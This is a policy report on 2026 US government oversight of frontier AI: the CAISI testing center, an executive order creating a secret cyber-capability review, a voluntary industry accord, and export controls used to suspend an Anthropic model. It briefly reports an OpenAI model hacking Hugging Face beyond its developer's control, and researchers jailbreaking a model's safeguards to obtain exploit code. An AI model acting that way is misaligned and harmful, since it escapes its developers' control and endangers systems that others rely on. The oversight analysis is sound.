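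CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Sometime before August, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and Congress began asking why. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the center's new name, CAISSI, fits that change.

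Control over the center seems to be moving towards the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage it in about April. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

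Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A center close to the president is more likely to get a lab to delay a launch, but its findings are less useful to the public if nobody outside the White House can read them. Outsiders currently have almost no way to tell which effect is stronger, because CAISI is not publishing.

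### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the two governments' testers came into conflict over access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

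The reason became clearer two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (described in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was by then reportedly helping to manage CAISI.

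A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". This makes some sense, because each additional organisation with access to a powerful model is another place it could leak from, and a government that expects to be a target has reason to want its own defences ready first.

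UK AISI is a small group of testers in an allied government, so letting it in adds much less risk than opening the model to customers. If the two governments test one after the other, testing also takes longer. Suppose a lab allows three weeks for government tests and each government needs two. If they work at the same time, both finish a week before the launch. If the Americans go first, the British have only one week left, and the lab must either postpone the launch or go ahead with half of the second test undone.

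The British institute is also the better funded of the two and the only one still publishing its results. A rule that made it wait would have deprived the labs of some of their most useful criticism and the public of most of what it learns from government testing. The immediate loss was probably smaller for Mythos 5.1, because UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests when that model came out.

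On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the news, said that neither the administration nor the two labs had responded to requests for comment. UK AISI's results support the Telegraph's account. Its December study included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, so the institute must have had access to an unreleased Anthropic model again within about four weeks of the reported reversal.

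## The US executive order of June 2026 and its review framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, addresses which unreleased models most need testing and who may use them before the public does. CAISI's agreements with the labs let officials test such models but cover neither question. Before signing Order 14409, Trump had revoked one order on frontier AI and refused to sign another.

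### From a reporting duty to an offer of access

President Biden signed the revoked order in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Companies training very large models had to tell the federal government about it, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Biden also ordered rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained such models. Neither duty entitled officials to use a model or delay its release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both duties as small compared with what the Trump administration has since built.

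The main reporting duty began at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. A company with 50,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this threshold in about 58 days, so it would know before starting whether a planned training run would pass it. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, because a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one, but the threshold was public and anyone could do the calculation.

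Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. For over a year nothing replaced the reporting duty. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises a Politico report, based on anonymous officials, that the White House split into three camps after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might use such models as weapons. David Sacks put innovation first. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

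On 21 May Trump planned to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but he abruptly refused after speaking with Sacks. The stated worry was that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported in *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Twelve days later he privately signed a version that allowed 30 days, without the usual ceremony.

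The Next Web described the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, whereas LaCasse described it as voluntary and found the draft and the final text nearly identical apart from the number of days. LaCasse's account fits better with how quickly the White House produced the final text. If it is right, Sacks's side got a shorter review period, and the officials who wanted a first look at the models kept the review process they had designed.

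The shorter window matters because labs now release models so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A 90-day review would have had to begin by 11 August, about three weeks before the company released the previous version, when the new model might not have been ready to test. A 30-day review could have begun as late as 10 October.

The two companies most affected welcomed the order. Anthropic called it an important step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right".

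### The benchmark and the NSA director's decision

The order, published in the Federal Register, gives three departments 60 days to build the review: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

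The departments must first develop a classified measure of a model's skill at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Unlike Biden's limit, this threshold concerns a skill that officials worry about. But nobody can apply it until there is a model to test, and a lab cannot calculate for itself where its next model will fall. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

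The NSA director then decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The wording is slightly ambiguous because the sentence giving the director "such a determination" follows one about determining the threshold. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both. Most readers have taken it to mean both.

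The departments also have to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A lab can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and the lab's intellectual property, which are meant to reassure labs that an agency will not leak a model or misuse what it learns. The order leaves the details of these conditions to the framework.

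### The 30 days end when partners get the model

The order allows the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". It sets no interval between the partners' access and general release. Many people mistakenly believe the order asks labs to show the government a model 30 days before the public gets it, and The Next Web's article on the signing described it this way.

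| Stage | Who can use the model outside the lab | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the model is covered | Officials, as far as the lab allows | None |
| Government access | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days |
| Early access | Federal agencies and trusted partners | None |
| General release | Any ordinary customer | None |

Suppose a lab gives the government a covered model on 1 March and uses the full 30 days. Partners get it on 31 March. If the lab then gives partners six weeks of early access, the public gets the model on 12 May, 72 days after the government did. Someone who misread the 30 days as the wait before public release would have expected the public launch on 31 March.

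The lab could also go faster, since 30 days is a maximum and three days would satisfy the text. The order does not specify what happens if a lab has no partner stage and plans to release a model to everyone at once. It also does not limit how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered, which could matter more to a lab's schedule than the 30 days.

The distinction affects how much defenders gain. In the earlier example, a model finds 1,000 flaws and developers can repair 20 a day. Suppose the government has the model alone for 30 days, and partners then have it for another 30 before the public launch. If agencies pass on their findings from the first day, developers finish the repairs on day 50. If agencies keep their findings to themselves, developers have only the second 30 days, and 400 flaws are still open at launch. The government's exclusive month therefore helps other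 defenders only to the extent that officials share their findings.

### What the clearinghouse is for

The order also made the Treasury responsible for passing on such findings. It gave Secretary Bessent 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs and patches come first.

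If five partners run the same model on the same software, its maintainer might receive the same report five times. A clearinghouse could save work by merging the reports and testing them before they reach the maintainer. Validation had become one of the main bottlenecks in Anthropic's own programme by the autumn.

But the order provides little for writing the patches. It tells the White House budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to developing AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, although the shortage is mostly in repair. The order also relies entirely on money that Congress has already approved.

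A clearinghouse that works well would hold a list of serious unpatched flaws in widely used software, which would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The order also does not require agencies to report every flaw they find to the software's developer. Such a requirement would have eased the NSA's conflict of interest and made the scheme easier for companies to trust.

Another provision is meant to help defenders who are unlikely to be early partners. It directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. However, a rural hospital probably has nobody with time to run such a model and mostly uses software it cannot repair itself, so it may gain more when its suppliers have the model.

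### What section 3(c) disclaims

Section 3(c) addresses the fear that a voluntary review would become a licence. It provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

The clause limits how officials may read section 3 of the order, but it does not forbid them from using powers from other sources. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which rest on a separate law, against two Anthropic models.

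The disclaimer also gave up little power. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order cites no such statute, and courts would quickly have blocked a permit requirement without one. Biden's order had at least cited a law as the basis for its reporting requirement.

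Labs also cannot enforce the order against the government. Its final section states, as executive orders usually do, that it creates no right enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the lab could not sue them for exceeding the 30-day limit. Its remedy would be to stop cooperating, which would be harder if it feared how officials might respond.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore the risks. The order's effect therefore depended largely on the framework, in which officials would have to turn phrases such as "as appropriate" into procedures.

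### The framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed this without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with staff from leading technology companies but chose not to publish it.

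The order classifies the benchmarking process but has no provision about keeping the framework secret. Outsiders know about the framework only through people who have seen it or heard about it, most of whom have spoken anonymously.

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The order itself makes no such exception. It defines a covered frontier model only by its cyber capabilities, so an open-weight model could meet the definition.

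There are practical reasons to exempt open models. American officials cannot make Chinese developers take part, and a review that slowed only American open models would put them at a disadvantage. The open models available in August were also less capable than the best closed ones. But the gap is only months, and a lab cannot undo an open release. If the exemption is as broad as reported, it would make more sense with an upper limit, so that an open model above the classified threshold still got a review before release.

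Gold (2026) found in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen the framework's text, and that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. Several senators had already written to the administration with questions.

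The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice because the White House had spent part of September discouraging the labs from giving new models to UK AISI.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found companies confused about the trusted-partner programme, though it described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The order calls for the lab and the government to select partners together. If CNBC's July report is right, officials were instead dictating the choices some weeks before they had finished the selection rules.

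### One agency sets the test and marks it

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, made two detailed criticisms in October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The first is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

There are two replies, neither fully convincing. The first is that the director has to consult several other officials, and that few organisations know as much about hacking as the NSA. But those officials can only object, not overrule the director, and expertise does not prevent errors. The second is that the decision has modest consequences as long as the framework is voluntary. Labs will complain about needless reviews if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, a dangerous model will escape review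 and nobody outside the government will have any way of noticing.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI labs for money. Agencies with the right clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

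This would give the NSA's methods a competent second reviewer, though not a fully independent one, because the Defense Department funds these centres and the NSA is part of that department. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder constraint if the assessor has to examine each model within a window of at most 30 days. Checking the benchmark once or twice a year instead would avoid that problem and still catch a badly placed threshold.

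### Who gets the model early

The federation also criticises the order for setting no criteria for trusted partners, which means nobody can judge whether an organisation qualifies. It wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be maintaining software that many hospitals depend on. An organisation could then see why it had been refused, and a lab could propose partners without guessing what officials wanted.

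Unpublished criteria also leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses its Democratic counterpart. There is no public evidence that anything similar has happened, but under the present arrangement the public might not find out if it did. A government could reasonably keep the list of partners secret, because thieves could use it to choose whose accounts to attack, but that is a much weaker reason for withholding the criteria.

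Critics also fear that secrecy helps the largest companies. On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the framework only with the biggest AI companies could distort the market and entrench their models. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) makes the same point about the companies left out of the August preview.

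But the large labs also bear the burden of the review. A small developer whose models are far below the threshold has nothing to submit, and a developer of open models may be exempt. A smaller company trying to catch up is at a disadvantage because it has to decide how much to invest in a model without knowing whether a review will delay the launch, while its larger rivals have read the procedure and know the officials who run it.

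Early access can distort other markets too. If only one of two competing security firms is a trusted partner, it can offer its customers a better service for weeks, and the order gives the other firm no way to appeal.

### How much has to stay secret

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If it published the tasks, labs could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become unreliable. The tasks might also reveal which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and which techniques it knows. Publishing the exact threshold would help a lab that wanted to keep its model just below it.

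Those reasons do not extend to the whole framework. A lab gains nothing by training a model on a deadline, and a foreign spy learns little from knowing which office receives an application. The September coalition accepted that some parts might legitimately be confidential but wanted the standards, structure and operating details to be public. In a statement published in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the review with bank supervision. He argued that auditors need to understand what counts as a violation. The comparison is good because bank regulators publish their rules but keep much of what they learn about each bank confidential.

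Secrecy also hurts the government. When a lab delays a launch, outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed their own procedure or improvised, and an administration that had followed it would have trouble proving that it had.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

Pressure on the White House grew over the summer after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The order's review was poorly suited to this kind of incident because it assesses what a model could do for a malicious user, while the Hugging Face case raised doubts about whether OpenAI could control its own model.

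On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that addresses the second problem. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. The accord has four points. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promise "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and that the staff responsible should have enough power to stop models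 from hacking other systems.

The accord gives the government no access to a model and no part in deciding when to release it. Under the accord, a company's controls and its auditor can cover a model that only the company's own staff are using, which the June order largely does not. But the auditor works for the company, and the published points do not require the auditor to tell officials what it finds.

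The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents would grow with the models' abilities. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

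Others thought a voluntary start was sensible. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord was in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but left other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". On the day he signed it, however, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

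### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton, who chairs it, also oversees much of the NSA's work as head of the intelligence community, so the new body does little to separate the review from the intelligence agencies.

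The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a study of the risks from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The last two topics lie outside the June order's definition of a covered model, so the study could become a reason to widen it. Clayton told CNBC that the meeting had also set up protocols and committees (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

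The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning was harsher in tone than anything in the accord, which has no way to punish a company that doesn't report incidents.

The accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same day, each will announce a timetable for technical controls that should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies committed less firmly to board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes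 the White House as saying they "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

Hiring an auditor in four weeks should be fairly easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators working in-house, but it may be harder for the other companies. The auditors may start a month before the companies have to settle the standards the auditors will check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force's 120 days run out around 12 February, less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it will probably have to give its advice before seeing a completed audit.

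## The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 launches, and whether the review is voluntary

In June 2026, while officials were still designing the voluntary review, the government restricted two of the most capable American models. It forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline three days after its public release, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected customers, a restriction that lasted 13 days. Neither case went through the June order's framework, which officials did not finish until August. But that framework is still secret, so the two cases are the best public evidence of how voluntary the review is.

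### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

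Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. After that, the model identified several software flaws and produced code demonstrating an exploit for one of them. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. In David Sacks's account, relayed by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic maintained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

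At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including people inside the United States and its own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

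Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. It did not explain what those services could do with the models, or why a ban meant to stop them should also cover civilians in countries such as Britain.

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, along with their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but a power company that officials have approved is probably a smaller risk than an anonymous subscriber.

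### The terms of Fable 5's return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

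In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell officials about malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing it and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

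Anthropic made more detailed promises. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It also promised computing power for government research, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat intelligence reports.

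Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was serious. But the developers drafting it have an interest in low scores, so officials would need to check the scoring themselves.

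### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and that Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to want to approve each customer.

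The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

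On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The difference matters because a company that only shares a list of names can still admit whomever it likes. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his employees.

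OpenAI did not want the process to "become the long-term default", and argued that the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limits because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote on X, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*.

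CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and Axios reported this the next day in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026). Altman expected the next launch to go much more smoothly.

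### What the two delays cost

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| When it acted | Three days after general release | Before general release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody at first; some organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks | About 20 companies, with more expected to follow |
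| Time until the public could use it | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known changes to the model or its safeguards | A stricter classifier | Unspecified |

The delays were similar in length, but Fable 5's did much more damage. People waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5, while some of Fable 5's customers had already built it into their products. Anthropic had offered subscribers the model at no extra cost until 22 June, and the suspension took up most of that period. Mythos 5's partners, who were using it to find flaws in important software, lost access for at least two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for many of them, including those abroad.

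OpenAI mainly lost time against its competitors. On 8 July, Elon Musk's company announced the public release of its leading model, Grok 4.5 (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, 2026). Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 nine days later.

The financial damage to Anthropic seems to have been mostly temporary. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that lifting the ban undid half to three-quarters of the harm to Anthropic's worst-case prospects. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days later rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses. FutureSearch also moved its median forecast for Anthropic's stock market debut from December to November.

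Foreign customers may take longer to reassure, because a foreign hospital choosing an American AI supplier now has to consider that the US government could switch the system off in an evening. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the abrupt ban showed the strategy behind the administration's programme to promote American AI exports was no longer relevant to decision makers.

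### How export controls can reach a model on American servers

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for particular goods, software or technology. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

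The law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". For example, if a company in California gives the technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, that can count as an export to India. This is how the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and users inside the United States.

It is less clear what a user of Fable 5 receives that could count as an export. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discuss possible answers.

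| What Commerce might be controlling | Why it could count as an export | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on servers in the lab's control, so ordinary users never receive them |
| The model's answers | An answer could contain information needed to develop a controlled item | The letter restricted the whole models and named no kind of answer |
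| Access to the running model | A user could distil the model from enough answers | The user sees no weights or source code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service |

The order depends on the last of these theories, because only a control on access would stop an ordinary foreigner from using the model. For deemed exports, the dispute is over whether answering someone's prompt "releases" the model's technology to them. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the rule on deemed exports, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because someone could distill the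 model.

Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability with surprisingly few examples, which makes the government's theory more plausible for AI than for ordinary software. But Fable 5 had a filter against distillation, and the dispute that led to the order was about hacking, so a theory based on distillation would justify the order by a different danger from the one that apparently prompted it.

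The two provisions that Lutnick cited raise further legal problems. One covers military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter barred citizens of every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The regulations also exempt some widely distributed software, which could have given Anthropic another defence.

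Lawyers have suggested other legal routes, but these have problems too. The Biden administration created an export control specifically for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it has an exception for "informational materials", which might cover an AI model's answers.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer defends the government's position, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export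 law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Even as the government reads it, export law applies only to exports and foreign persons, so it does not create a general licensing requirement for AI model releases. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A lab that verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans after receiving the same letter. Requiring a licence for purely domestic releases would need another statute, and Lutnick's letter cited none that would authorise it.

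No court has settled these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government, arguing that the directive exceeded the export control act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

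### Why the companies complied

Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate but obeyed it within hours. Defying it would have exposed the company to prosecution, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days it took to negotiate an end to the controls. Anthropic was still in court over the Pentagon's February decision to label it a supply chain risk, even though a federal judge had found that decision unconstitutional.

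OpenAI had received no order, but it had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best model. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every lab. Ten days before GPT-5.6's limited launch, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly warned that developers knew they could face legal and financial backlash if they went ahead without the government's approval.

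Fear is only part of the explanation. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic took its models down. Companies can also gain from a voluntary scheme. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that it lets large labs gain legitimacy from the government, shape the rules and protect their position against smaller rivals. OpenAI's objections in June suggest it did not value these benefits enough to want officials choosing its customers. It seems more likely that OpenAI expected a two-week delay to hurt it less than a fight.

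### Whether officials approve releases

When Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's clause against mandatory licensing and described all tests and meetings as voluntary.

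The denial is legally defensible for GPT-5.6, since no known order prevented OpenAI from launching it, but it does not describe what happened to Fable 5. In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license". When he lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI also said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie.

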